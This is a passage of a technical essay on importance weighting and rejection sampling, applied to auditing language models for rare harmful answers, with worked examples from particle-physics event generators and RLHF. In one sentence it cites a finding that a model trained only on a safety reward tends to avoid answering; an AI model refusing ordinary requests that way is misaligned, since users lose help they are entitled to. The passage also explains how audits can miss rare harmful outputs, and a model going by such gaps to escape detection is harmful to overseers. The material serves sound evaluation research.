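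L = −Σ wᵢ log D(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ − (average of log(1 − D) over generated events).

The first term is a self-normalised weighted average, so with enough training events it equals the average of −log D under the target π. As with the classifier for reweighted image generators, the best discriminator against a generator with distribution m is π(x)/(π(x) + m(x)). The two networks are therefore in equilibrium when m equals π. Generated events all have weight 1.

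The method computes the weighted average separately for each training batch, which introduces a small bias. Over many batches, each event's average weight equals the probability that SIR would give it in a pool the size of one batch. In the running example, even a perfect generator would learn to give harmful answers 4.3% of the time with batches of 100, and 6.7% with batches of 1,000. Backes and colleagues used batches of 1,265 for their collider test.

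The first test used a curve with two humps and a million weighted training events. The GAN reproduced the curve equally well whether the information was in the weights, in the density of the events or in both. Most generated events needed a correction of less than 3% to match the true curve, but the corrections were larger in the tails. In a second test, with events spread around a ring, corrections in the tails reached 25%.

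The collider test used collisions that produce a pair of muons. The weights came from a deliberately crude event generator and spanned more than 25 orders of magnitude. The table shows how far into the tails each sample reached.

| Sample | Events | Muon energy | Mass of the muon pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted training events | 500,000 | 6 TeV | beyond 250 GeV |
| Standard unweighting | 1,000 | 1 TeV | 110 GeV |
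| GAN | 30 million | about 4.5 TeV | about 250 GeV |

Rejection sampling kept 0.22% of the training events. Backes and colleagues estimate that it would have needed up to 100 times as many to match the GAN. But the GAN produced too few events where training events were scarce, and its 30 million events contain much less information than 30 million independent draws from the target would.

An auditor could easily overlook an error that a GAN has learned from its training sample. Suppose the GAN in the running example learns from 1,000 weighted answers that happen to include two harmful ones. It would learn a harmful share of about 13%, although the correct share is 7.2%. Measuring the share in a million generated answers would again give about 13%, with a standard error of only 0.03 percentage points. If the training sample contained no harmful answers, the GAN would learn nothing about them.

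### Flows with a rejection step

A GAN doesn't compute the probability of its outputs, so Backes and colleagues had to estimate the corrections by sorting events into bins and comparing the counts with those from a very large reference sample. Binning is feasible for a few physical quantities but not for text.

A normalizing flow passes uniform random numbers through an invertible function, whose derivatives give the exact probability density m(x) of each output. The user can therefore compute the remaining weight π(x)/m(x), up to a constant, and use it for rejection sampling. Errors in the network then lower the acceptance rate but don't distort the sample, unless the user underestimates the largest weight, which is a common problem in rejection sampling.

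Bothmann and colleagues trained flows to propose collisions, using a method called flow matching, and then unweighted the results. For an electron-positron pair with five gluons, the flow raised the acceptance rate from 0.007% to 1.29%. For a top-quark pair with four gluons, it raised the rate from 0.23% to 5.8%, while an older type of flow reduced it to 0.04%. These rates assume that overweights may contribute up to 0.1% of the total.

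Even an excellent flow needs the rejection step. For an electron-positron pair with one gluon, the effective sample size was 99% of the actual one, but unweighting still discarded 42% of the events. This is possible because the effective sample size depends on all the weights, while rejection depends on the largest ones. The maximum weight was about 1.7 times the average, so the flow produced some events about 1.7 times too rarely.

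The same correction works for language models, because multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the exact probability of a whole answer. A fine-tuned model can then serve as the proposal for rejection sampling, as it did for the GPT-2 biographies.

### Reward fine-tuning as unweighting

RLHF ideally produces an unweighted sampler for the reward-tilted distribution, though it isn't usually described as unweighting. The reward can be directly related to a density ratio, as in an example from *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). There, the reward is a log-density correction, positive for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The optimum is then exactly the desired distribution.

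Developers rarely apply a correction after fine-tuning. They release the trained model, often called a policy, and plain samples from it represent its own distribution m exactly, without a pool or Markov chain. Whether those samples also represent the tilted target π has to be tested.

Training can stop early, and the network may also be unable to represent the target distribution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses this second case for RLHF, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. The outputs in the example are three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 are valid. The target is the base model restricted to these nine, but the policy generates each token from the previous one alone, so it cannot use the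 first token when generating the last.

This kind of policy cannot match the target exactly. The one that minimises KL(target‖policy) covers all nine valid sequences, but only about 39% of its outputs are valid, and the divergence is still 1.02. KL(policy‖target) is infinite if the policy ever produces an invalid sequence, since the target never does. A policy that avoids all invalid sequences can produce at most three of the nine valid ones, because each middle token must lead to a single last token and can therefore follow only a single first token. An auditor who judged this second policy by its validity would give it a perfect score, even though at least two thirds of the valid sequences would be missing from its outputs.

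### What missing behaviours cost in each direction

As the first section showed, a policy falls short of the RLHF objective's maximum by β · KL(policy‖target). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this direction as mode-seeking, because it penalises the policy only where the policy puts probability. The opposite direction, KL(target‖policy), is mode-covering, because it penalises the policy for leaving out any part of the target.

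The next table shows both KL divergences for policies that give ordinary and flattering answers in the right ratio but produce too few harmful ones. Values are in nats (natural logarithms).

| Harmful share under the policy | KL(policy‖target) | KL(target‖policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2% (the target) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 0.069 | 0.238 |
| One in a million | 0.074 | 0.732 |
| 0 | 0.074 | infinite |

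At a temperature of 1, a policy that never gives harmful answers loses only 0.074 on the objective and still achieves 61% of the possible improvement over the base model. Once harmful answers are down to 0.1%, removing them completely lowers the objective by another 0.005.

The shortfall is even smaller if the behaviour depends on the prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) expresses the shortfall as an average over prompts. If only one prompt in 100 is like the running example and training is perfect on the rest, a model that misses all the harmful answers has an average shortfall of 0.0007.

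Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, works in the mode-seeking direction when the reward includes the KL penalty. It draws answers from the current policy and adjusts their probabilities according to the penalised reward. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(target‖policy) instead. Its gradient is

∇KL(π‖m) = −E_π[∇ log m(x)] = −E_m[(π(x)/m(x)) ∇ log m(x)].

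DPG is ordinary training on samples from the target distribution, except that the samples come from the policy and are weighted. In the running example, when training starts from the base model, DPG gives a sampled harmful answer 25 times the weight of a flattering one. The penalised reward is the logarithm of the weight, so before any baseline is subtracted, the harmful answer's reward is only 3.3 times the flattering one's. But with either method, a batch without harmful answers contains no direct information about them, and larger weights make the gradient noisier.

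The error can also go the other way, leaving a rare behaviour more common than it is under the target. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when it samples that output, so bad outputs become harder to remove as they become rarer. In an idealised case with two possible outputs and no KL penalty, the bad output's probability p eventually falls at a rate proportional to p², so each halving takes about twice as long as the one before.

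Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the effect with DistilGPT2, a small language model that completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of completions with words from a list, mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first but made little further progress. A method that also trained a second model to find low-reward outputs reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward. The researchers trained the second model in the mode-covering direction so that it would find as many different kinds of bad output as possible.

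Neither KL divergence is sensitive to a policy showing a rare behaviour too often. Suppose a behaviour should occur once in a million answers but the policy still shows it once in 1,000. KL(policy‖target) can then be as low as about 0.006, and KL(target‖policy) as low as about 0.001, even though the behaviour is 1,000 times too common.

### Measuring the distance to the target

To measure how far a policy is from its target, an auditor needs the normalising constant Z. In the notation of the first section,

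KL(m‖π) = E_m[log(m(x)/(p(x)w(x)))] + log Z,

KL(π‖m) = E_π[log(p(x)w(x)/m(x))] − log Z.

The first average requires samples from the policy, and the second requires samples from the target. Everything else in both comes directly from the two models and the reward.

It might seem easiest to estimate Z from the policy's own samples. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, use a training loss that, for samples from the current policy, exactly equals the shortfall on the objective in the limit of unlimited data. The underlying identity uses the penalised reward s(x) = r(x) − β log(m(x)/p(x)):

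β log E_m[e^{s(x)/β}] − E_m[s(x)] = β · KL(m‖π).

This holds because e^{s/β} equals p(x)w(x)/m(x), whose average under m is Z. The identity requires the policy to give positive probability to everything in the target. If a policy never gives harmful answers but gives the other two kinds in the right ratio, s is the same for every answer it produces. The left-hand side is then zero, although the true divergence is 0.074. If the policy gives a harmful answer once in a million, the identity holds, but nearly every sample of practical size still gives an estimate of zero.

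Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead use sequential Monte Carlo to bound log Z from both sides. The method gives an unbiased estimate of Z, and because the logarithm is concave, the average log of this estimate is at most log Z. For the upper bound, they place one exact target sample among the partial outputs and prevent selection from removing it. The average log of the estimate is then at least log Z. The difference between the bounds also limits how far the sampler's output is from the target.

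The simplest version uses a single complete draw. In the running example, where the true value of log Z is 0.334, the lower bound is then the average log weight under the base model, 0.142, and the upper bound is the average log weight under the target, 0.723. With 1,000 complete draws and no selection along the way, the bounds tighten to 0.331 and 0.336.

These are bounds on averages, so a single run can violate them. A run of 500 draws, one of which is an exact target sample, has a 56% chance of containing no harmful answer. In that case, the estimate for the upper bound is about 0.26, below the true value. An auditor needs enough runs, with enough independent target samples, to include the rare behaviour.

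Rejection sampling gives exact samples from the target distribution when the weight has a known maximum, as with a classifier's probability. Zhao and colleagues also get exact samples for infilling, where the task is to write the beginning of a text whose ending is given. They have the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last ten as the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the distribution of beginnings for that ending.

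### Measured values for PPO and distributional policy gradient

The 2024 experiments used a TinyStories model and GPT-2 medium, which were small even then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the table's first task, the weight was a classifier's probability that a children's story was toxic, and in the second it was a classifier's probability that a product review gave one star. The third task was infilling. Each cell shows KL(policy‖target) first and KL(target‖policy) second.

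| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |

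PPO and DPG train the policy directly. The other rows show four ways to train the look-ahead functions from the previous section. Zhao and colleagues tested these functions by multiplying them into the base model's next-token probabilities, with no selection afterwards.

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(policy‖target), the direction it minimises, while DPG and the contrastive twists had lower KL(target‖policy) than PPO. On the reviews, PPO did worse than both in both directions, although its results varied a lot. The largest difference was on infilling. PPO's KL(target‖policy) of 14.1 means a typical target sample (by geometric mean) was about 1.3 million times less likely under the policy than under the target. For DPG, the factor was about 130. DPG could learn from exact target samples on this task, whereas PPO learned only from its own outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate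 the effect of the KL direction.

The divergences are all finite, because a language model normally gives every next token a positive probability. A missing behaviour produces a large log ratio on the few target samples that contain it. If no target sample contains it, the measured divergence can look small.

Counting categories has a similar weakness. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) groups answers by the perspective they express and finds the policy closest to the RLHF optimum for any given set of perspective shares. This policy keeps the optimum's proportions within every group, and any other policy with the same shares is further away. In the running example, suppose the target spreads its harmful answers evenly over 1,000 texts, but the policy's harmful answers are all the same text. The three category shares can still match exactly, even though KL(policy‖target) is 0.49.

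Comparable measurements in both directions seem to be scarce for current large models, but recent work gives indirect evidence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discuss a common finding in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is correct. Training often raises the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt but lowers the share it solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a model that solves each of ten problems 30% of the time would solve about 97% of them within ten attempts. If training made it always solve six and never solve the other four, the one-attempt share would double to 60%, but the ten-attempt share would fall to 60%. Li and colleagues criticise the usual mode-seeking penalty and argue for other divergences.

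### When the target itself has little variety

A narrow policy doesn't have to be far from its target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings define targets that concentrate on few outputs, with either direction of KL penalty. A policy that trained perfectly would then also have little variety. For the usual penalty, the ratio between two outputs under the target is

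π(x)/π(y) = (p(x)/p(y)) · e^{(r(x) − r(y))/β}.

If two correct answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the target as under the base model, whatever the temperature. If the base model gives one of them 900 times as often as the other, a model trained to match the target without any error will do the same.

When the rewards differ, a low temperature favours the highest one very strongly. Halving the temperature in the running example squares the weights to 1, 16 and 10,000, and the harmful share rises from 7.2% to 80%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound for the share of the best strategy, where a strategy is a group of outputs. If this strategy has share q under the reference model and its reward is at least Δ above every other, its share under the target is at least

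q / (q + (1 − q)e^{−Δ/β}).

Harmful answers have q = 0.001 and Δ = 3.22, so by the bound they make up at least 95% of the target distribution at any temperature below about 0.33. An auditor who reweights a base model therefore needs to know the temperature as well as the reward, and even a modest error in the temperature can greatly change the result.

Some training has no KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes pure reward maximisation as a common approach for tasks with verifiable answers. Without the penalty, the objective has no reward-tilted distribution as its target. If many correct answers tie for the highest reward, the objective doesn't determine how often the model gives each one, so an auditor cannot infer the policy from the base model and the reward. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a model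 that maximises only a safety reward tends to avoid answering.

Researchers have also proposed objectives with more varied targets. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only counteracts the pressure towards a single outcome and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a small algorithmic change that defines a target with several modes. If a developer has used either method, the usual exponential weights describe the wrong target.

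### Predicting a policy or sampling it

These gaps don't matter to an auditor who samples the released model to learn what that model does. A thousand plain samples are independent draws from the model's own distribution, so the usual error bars apply, and the auditor doesn't need the reward, the temperature or Z. If the developer intended a harmful share of 7.2% but the policy gives 1%, the correct figure for this audit is 1%.

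The gap between the trained policy and the tilted distribution matters when the auditor has only the base model and the reward and tries to predict what the trained policy will do. An exact sample from the tilted distribution could contain 72 harmful answers in 1,000 while the policy gives none, because those answers never came up during training. The prediction can also be too favourable, because a strong penalty in the reward may reduce a behaviour to one in a million answers under the tilted distribution while the policy still shows it once in 10,000.

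An auditor who can compute probabilities under both the base model and the policy can test such a prediction. If the policy matched the target, each harmful answer from the reweighted sample would be 72 times as likely under the policy as under the base model, and each flattering answer 2.9 times as likely. If the flattering answers show the predicted increase but the harmful ones are less likely than under the base model, the policy has missed at least the harmful part of the target. The test needs no samples from the policy, so it works even for answers that the policy would almost never give. But it covers only the texts in the sample, and the policy may still give harmful answers with different content or wording.

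## What unweighting costs, and when to keep the weights

An auditor who works from a base model and a reward rather than a trained policy must either unweight the outputs or keep their weights. Which option uses fewer resources depends on what it takes to generate an output, what it takes to review one, and how uneven the weights are.

### Two measures of efficiency

The unweighting efficiency e is the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, the average weight divided by the largest:

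e = Z/M.

The effective-sample fraction f is Kish's effective sample size divided by the number of draws. In a large sample it equals the squared mean weight over the mean squared weight:

f = Z²/E[w²],

where E averages over the proposal. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives the equivalent form f = 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is again the coefficient of variation of the weights.

In the running example, Z is 1.396 and M is 100. The mean squared weight is 0.900 · 1 + 0.099 · 16 + 0.001 · 10,000 = 12.484, so e is 1.4% and f is 15.6%.

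The first measure can never exceed the second. Since no weight is larger than M, w² is at most M · w for every output. Averaging both sides gives E[w²] ≤ M · Z, and therefore

f = Z²/E[w²] ≥ Z²/(M · Z) = Z/M = e.

*Inference with finite time series II* (2025) gives the same proof for a finite set of weights. The two measures are equal only if every weight is either zero or M, as with a filter that removes curse words. Unweighting then loses nothing, because the discarded outputs had zero weight.

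Keeping the weights is called importance sampling. Chen (2005), in *Another look at rejection sampling through importance sampling*, showed that rejection sampling is inferior to it as measured by the chi-square distance between proposal and target, and reached similar conclusions about rejection control, which thins only the low-weight draws. So any reason to unweight must come from what happens to the outputs afterwards.

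### One large weight

Suppose the base model in the running example also gives an answer with weight 1,000 once in every ten million draws. Such answers make up only 0.007% of the target. They lower f only from 15.6% to 15.5%, but they lower e from 1.4% to 0.14% because M is now 1,000. The measured value of e depends on how many answers the auditor draws. With a million draws, the auditor has a 90% chance of missing these answers and measuring e as 1.4%, while with 100 million the auditor will almost certainly find one and measure 0.14%.

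Bauer, Tackmann and Thaler make this their main argument for f in *GenEvA (II)* (2008). Their event generator, GenEvA, proposes collisions with a parton shower, a fast approximate simulation of how quarks and gluons split, and then reweights them. When they compared it with MadEvent, an established generator, they declined to report unweighting efficiencies because two runs of the same program could give very different values, depending on whether they reached the tail of the weight distribution. They also objected that the usual remedy, discarding events with very large weights, introduces an error that is hard to quantify.

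However, f has the same problem as e, although it is more stable. The earlier pilot of 500 answers, none of them harmful, overstated e by a factor of 23. It also overstates f by a factor of four, at 68%. With one harmful answer among the 500, e comes out at 1.5% and f at 10%.

The argument for e depends on how the samples are processed later. In their flow-matching paper, Bothmann and colleagues report both measures but treat e as the crucial one for a generator that feeds a slow detector simulation. The two measures also require different training, because reducing the variance of an estimate means making the weights similar on average, whereas raising e means reducing the largest weight.

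The term "effective sample size" can mislead here, because a later paper by Bothmann and colleagues on complete collision processes uses it both for the number of draws times e and for Kish's formula. The two differ by a factor of 11 in the running example. The first use has some precedent, since a 2021 review, *Advances in Importance Sampling*, lists one over the largest normalised weight as an alternative effective sample size. This equals the summed weight divided by the largest weight, which is how many outputs rejection sampling would keep on average if it took M from the same sample.

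### The cost rule

Let g now stand for the cost of generating an output and computing its weight, and r for the cost of reviewing it. If an auditor keeps the weights, one effective output takes 1/f draws, all of which need generating and reviewing. If the auditor unweights, it takes 1/e draws, but only the survivor needs a review. The costs per effective output are

- weights kept: (g + r)/f
- unweighted: g/e + r

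Unweighting is cheaper when

r/g > (1/e − 1/f) / (1/f − 1).

In the running example, the right-hand side is (71.6 − 6.4)/5.4, or about 12. Unweighting is therefore the better choice when reviewing an answer costs more than about 12 times as much as generating it.

Suppose generating and scoring an answer costs one cent. With an automatic classifier that also costs one cent per answer, an effective output costs 13 cents with weights and 73 cents without. With a human reader at $5 per answer, it costs $32.09 with weights and $5.72 without. If an expensive judge supplies the weights, its fee is part of g, because the auditor pays it for every draw, including those that rejection sampling discards. An auditor can also run the classifier on all the weighted draws and give the reader only the unweighted ones.

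Frederix and Vitos (2026), in *Event generation with exponential scaling in multiplicity using AmpliCol*, describe a case where keeping the weights is clearly attractive. Quarks and gluons carry a charge called colour, and the exact calculation for all colour arrangements becomes very slow as particles are added. Their program, AmpliCol, first generates unweighted events with a simplified treatment of colour, then gives each event a weight equal to the exact result divided by the simplified one. These weights are nearly constant, so keeping them loses less than 2.5% of the effective sample size (f stays above 97.5%), even for the most complicated collisions they tested. A second round of unweighting keeps about 60–80% of the events. Frederix and Vitos conclude that keeping the weights significantly outperforms unweighting, except where later processing is particularly slow.

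For this exception, where f is 97.5%, the cost rule favours unweighting once later processing takes 9 times as long as generation if e is 80%, or 25 times as long if e is 60%. The hardest processes took AmpliCol one to two days per 100,000 events, or one to two seconds per event, so a detector simulation that takes minutes per event is past either threshold. But unweighting then saves at most 2.5% of the processing time, since the largest possible saving is 1 − f, compared with 84% in the running example. The AmpliCol result also applies only to the second set of weights. The first step still uses ordinary rejection sampling, with all its losses.

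A sampler with a high f can still be slow, because g also differs between samplers. For collisions that produce six quarks or gluons, GenEvA had an f of 30% and MadEvent 81%, but GenEvA took 160 milliseconds per effective event and MadEvent took 1,900. Part of this gap arose because MadEvent generates each combination of particle types separately and discards the surplus. It took 330 milliseconds per effective event for a single combination.

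When the weighted sample becomes too large to process, Bauer and colleagues also suggest unweighting only the events below a threshold weight as a compromise. Other physicists use the same partial unweighting when they reduce the maximum weight to gain efficiency. As the threshold rises from zero to M, the effective sample size per draw falls from f to e, while the effective sample size per surviving event rises from f to 1. Bauer and colleagues give a formula for the first quantity, but when they time samples with "90%" efficiency they must mean the second, because several of their values of f are well below 90% and the first quantity can only fall from f.

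With a threshold of 4 in the running example, partial unweighting keeps 325 of 1,000 draws, with an effective sample size of 128. Each effective output therefore requires 7.8g + 2.5r. This is the least of the three options when reviewing an output takes between 0.4 and 42 times the resources of generating one.

### Why f overstates the evidence about harmful answers

All these comparisons use f as the value of a weighted draw. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) instead defines the effective sample size as the ratio of the variance of an estimate from independent target draws to the variance of the weighted estimate. This ratio depends on what the auditor is estimating. Kish's formula approximates it using only the weights.

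To see how the approximation fails, let h(x) be 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others, and let μ be the harmful share under the target, 7.2%. The error of the self-normalised weighted average is

Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − μ) / Σ wᵢ.

In a large sample of n draws, the denominator is close to nZ. Each term in the numerator averages to zero, so the variance of the estimate is about

E[w²(h − μ)²] / (nZ²) = (1/n) · E_π[(w/Z) · (h − μ)²],

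where E_π averages over the target. For n independent draws from the target, the variance is E_π[(h − μ)²]/n, which equals μ(1 − μ)/n.

If an output's weight were unrelated to whether the output is harmful, the average of the product would equal the product of the averages. Since E_π[w/Z] is 1/f, the weighted estimate's variance would then be 1/f times that of the independent estimate, as Kish's formula implies. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, lists weak correlation between the weight and the measured quantity as a condition for using the formula. Xi'an (2010), in *Effective sample size*, also starts from the variance of the self-normalised average.

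In the running example, the correlation is nearly as strong as possible, because the harmful answers are exactly the ones with weight 100. The average E[w²(h − μ)²] is 10 · 0.928² for the harmful answers plus 2.484 · 0.072² for the rest, or 8.63. Dividing by Z² gives 4.43, compared with μ(1 − μ) = 0.0665 for an independent draw. A weighted draw is therefore worth 0.0665/4.43, or 1.5%, of an independent one, about a tenth of the value given by f.

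The table below shows the same calculation for each kind of answer. The last column is the cost rule's result with the draw's actual value in place of f.

| Share to estimate | Value of a weighted draw | Unweighting wins when a review costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.1% | 6 times generation |
| Flattering | 23.4% | 21 times generation |
| Harmful | 1.5% | 0.08 times generation |
| Kish's formula | 15.6% | 12 times generation |

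For the harmful share, unweighting is cheaper at almost any review cost. It needs 71.6 draws for each independent output, 8% more than the 66.6 that keeping the weights needs for the same precision, but the auditor reviews one answer instead of 67. Even with the one-cent classifier, unweighting costs 73 cents and keeping the weights costs $1.33. With the human reader, keeping the weights costs $334.

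Rejection sampling keeps every harmful answer here. It discards only ordinary and flattering answers, and a few of those are enough to establish how common they are.

Since w is at most M, the variance formula also implies that the weighted estimate has at most M/Z times the variance of the independent one. In large samples, a weighted draw is therefore worth at least e of an independent draw, whatever the auditor wants to estimate. For harmful answers, it is worth very close to this minimum because they have the largest weight. For any rare behaviour whose outputs all have the same large weight, a weighted draw is worth roughly Z divided by that weight.

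No formula based on the weights alone can detect the problem. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) lists five properties that such formulas should have. For instance, if two of six draws share all the weight equally, the formula should give two. A formula can have all five properties and still give the same value for harmful answers as for flattering ones. The *Advances in Importance Sampling* review warns that a high effective sample size does not show that the method works, although a low one is a sign of trouble. An auditor should therefore estimate the variance separately for each behaviour. This estimate also fails when a batch contains no harmful answers, because every h is then zero and so is the estimated variance.

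### More particles, lower efficiency

Weights usually become more uneven as outputs become more complicated. The flow-matching paper measured this for an electron-positron pair produced with one to five gluons, using both the standard adaptive sampler VEGAS and the trained flow.

| Final-state particles | f, VEGAS | e, VEGAS | f, flow | e, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.7% | 4.2% | 99.0% | 57.6% |
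| 4 | 10.5% | 0.67% | 92.8% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 0.10% | 77.2% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.02% | 48.7% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 0.007% | 28% | 1.3% |

The values of e again allow overweights, so the strict efficiencies would be even lower. With VEGAS, each added gluon divides e by about five and f by about three. With the flow, both decline more slowly, but e still falls much faster than f. Under the rule for when to unweight, users of the flow should unweight seven-particle samples once later processing takes about 29 times as much computation as generation.

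How fast f falls depends on the process. For a pair of top quarks, f under VEGAS fell only from 26% with one gluon to 7% with four. Frederix and Vitos report that the first step of AmpliCol needs 2.5 to 3 times as many evaluations per unweighted event for each extra particle.

A better proposal also has to be trained, but only once, however many outputs the auditor then generates. In their work on complete processes, Bothmann and colleagues chose when to stop training by minimising the total time for training and generation. For an electron-positron pair with four jets, the best stopping point was 100 training rounds for a million events and 3,600 for a billion. Including training, the flows were 4.2 times as fast as the standard sampler for a million events and 79 times as fast for a billion, although the standard sampler's time for a billion events is an extrapolation. An auditor who wants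 1,000 transcripts would spread the time spent training a special proposal over far fewer outputs.

### Long answers from language models

For language models, the number of tokens plays the role of the number of particles. Suppose the weight of an answer is a product of one factor per token, and the logarithm of each factor is independent and normally distributed with variance 0.01. A typical factor is then within about 10% of its median, so no single token matters much. For an answer of L tokens, the log-weight is normal with variance v = 0.01 · L. If its mean is m, then

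E[w] = e^(m + v/2), E[w²] = e^(2m + 2v), and f = E[w]²/E[w²] = e^(−v).

| Tokens | f | Answers needed for an effective sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2,700 |
| 200 | 14% | 7,400 |
| 500 | 0.67% | 148,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 22 million |

Each of the 22 million answers is also ten times as long as those in the first row. The error still shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it does for short answers, but the constant in front grows exponentially. *Monte Carlo methods*, a set of UBC lecture notes, makes this point with a similar Gaussian example.

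An auditor might not notice how bad the weights are. Kish's effective sample size is never below one, so the f estimated from a batch of 1,000 answers is always at least 0.1%. For answers of 1,000 tokens, 0.1% is more than 20 times the true value.

The unweighting efficiency e is even lower, and it falls as the run gets larger because normal log-weights have no maximum. For answers of 100 tokens, e is 3.7% in a typical run of 10,000 draws and 1.3% in a typical run of a million, while f stays at 37%. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave researchers, calculates that the standard deviation of the log-weight must be below 0.0035 for unweighting to lose no more than about 1% of 10,000 samples. A standard deviation of 0.1, which a single token contributes in the example above, would lower f by 1%.

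These losses apply when the weight contains a ratio of two models' probabilities, or when rewards add up along the answer. If the base model is the proposal and each whole answer gets a single reward, longer answers do not by themselves make the weights more uneven. With a prompted or fine-tuned proposal, the weight contains the ratio again. A prompt that makes harmful answers ten times as common may also change the probabilities of hundreds of unrelated words, and on long answers the added variance can outweigh the gain.

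Researchers who train language models have the same difficulty when they reuse answers from an earlier version of a model. *Stable Asynchrony* notes that small shifts in token probabilities can let a few answers dominate an update, and that practical systems limit extreme weights, which introduces some bias. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes another standard remedy, correcting each token separately without multiplying the ratios. This steadies training, but it does not give an auditor the weight of a whole answer, which is needed to estimate the harmful share. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead applies the weights incrementally with sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps the original target but produces outputs with shared ancestors.

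There are far fewer published measurements of f for language models than for collisions. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports two values from a test in which the proposal and the reference were the same model. The method trains a model on partly written answers whose log-weight decreases with every token. An answer that ends early stops losing weight while the others keep losing it, which favours short answers regardless of their quality. In the test, this made the weighted average length 25.9 tokens shorter than the unweighted one and reduced f to 8.4%. The correction subtracts the unfinished answers' average loss per token from each finished answer's log-weight. With it, the difference in length almost disappeared and f rose to 99.7%.

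Neither value indicates how efficient reweighting would be between two different models. The test does show that a low f can come from faulty bookkeeping rather than a poor proposal. An auditor who weights unfinished answers can run the same check by comparing the average length with and without weights. With two different models, a gap may appear because the target really favours shorter answers, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on finished answers only.

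## Rare behaviours in an audit sample

An auditor with an unweighted sample will usually start by counting the outputs that show a given behaviour. For a rare behaviour, the count is often zero. How to interpret a zero depends on the sample size and on which distribution the outputs actually come from.

### What zero sightings show

If a behaviour has probability p, a single output lacks it with probability 1 − p, and m independent outputs all lack it with probability

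(1 − p)^m.

If a behaviour never appears in a sample of m outputs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is the rate p that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^m = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is close to 3/m for samples of more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. The upper limit is therefore about 3% for a sample of 100 outputs and 0.3% for a sample of 1,000.

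In the running example, harmful answers make up 7.2% of the target, so an exact sample of 100 almost always contains some. Other samplers do much worse:

| Source of 100 independent transcripts | Harmful share | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampler | 7.2% | 0.06% |
| SIR with pools of 100 | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| SIR with pools of 10 | 0.89% | 41% |
| Rejection sampler with a cap of 4 | 0.31% | 73% |
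| Base model | 0.10% | 90% |

An auditor who uses the capped sampler, whose maximum weight is too low, will probably see no harmful answers and report that at most 3% of answers are harmful. This is true of the sampler, which gives harmful answers 0.31% of the time, but false of the target, which gives them 7.2% of the time. A larger sample doesn't help. With 1,000 transcripts the auditor would see about three harmful answers, and the usual 95% interval for that count, from 0.06% to 0.9%, still excludes the target's rate.

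The limit of 3/m also requires independent outputs. Suppose the auditor draws one pool of 1,000 answers from the base model, finds nothing harmful, and picks 1,000 transcripts from it by weight. The formula gives a limit of 0.3% for the base model only. If 0.3% of the base model's answers were harmful and each had a weight of 100, they would contribute 0.3 to the average weight, compared with about 1.3 from the other answers, and would make up 19% of the target. The pool therefore supports a limit of 19%, and only if the auditor knows that no weight exceeds 100. Without a known maximum weight, the pool gives no upper limit.

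Mistakes in reading weaken the limit further. If a reader recognises only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/m.

Even an exact unweighted sample is nearly useless for behaviours much rarer than 1/m. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that the observed frequency is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The paper uses the term "low probability estimation" for telling such cases apart. Most methods for it sample from a distribution in which the behaviour is more common, then work back to its probability under the original distribution.

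### Harmful answers that turn up after thousands of attempts

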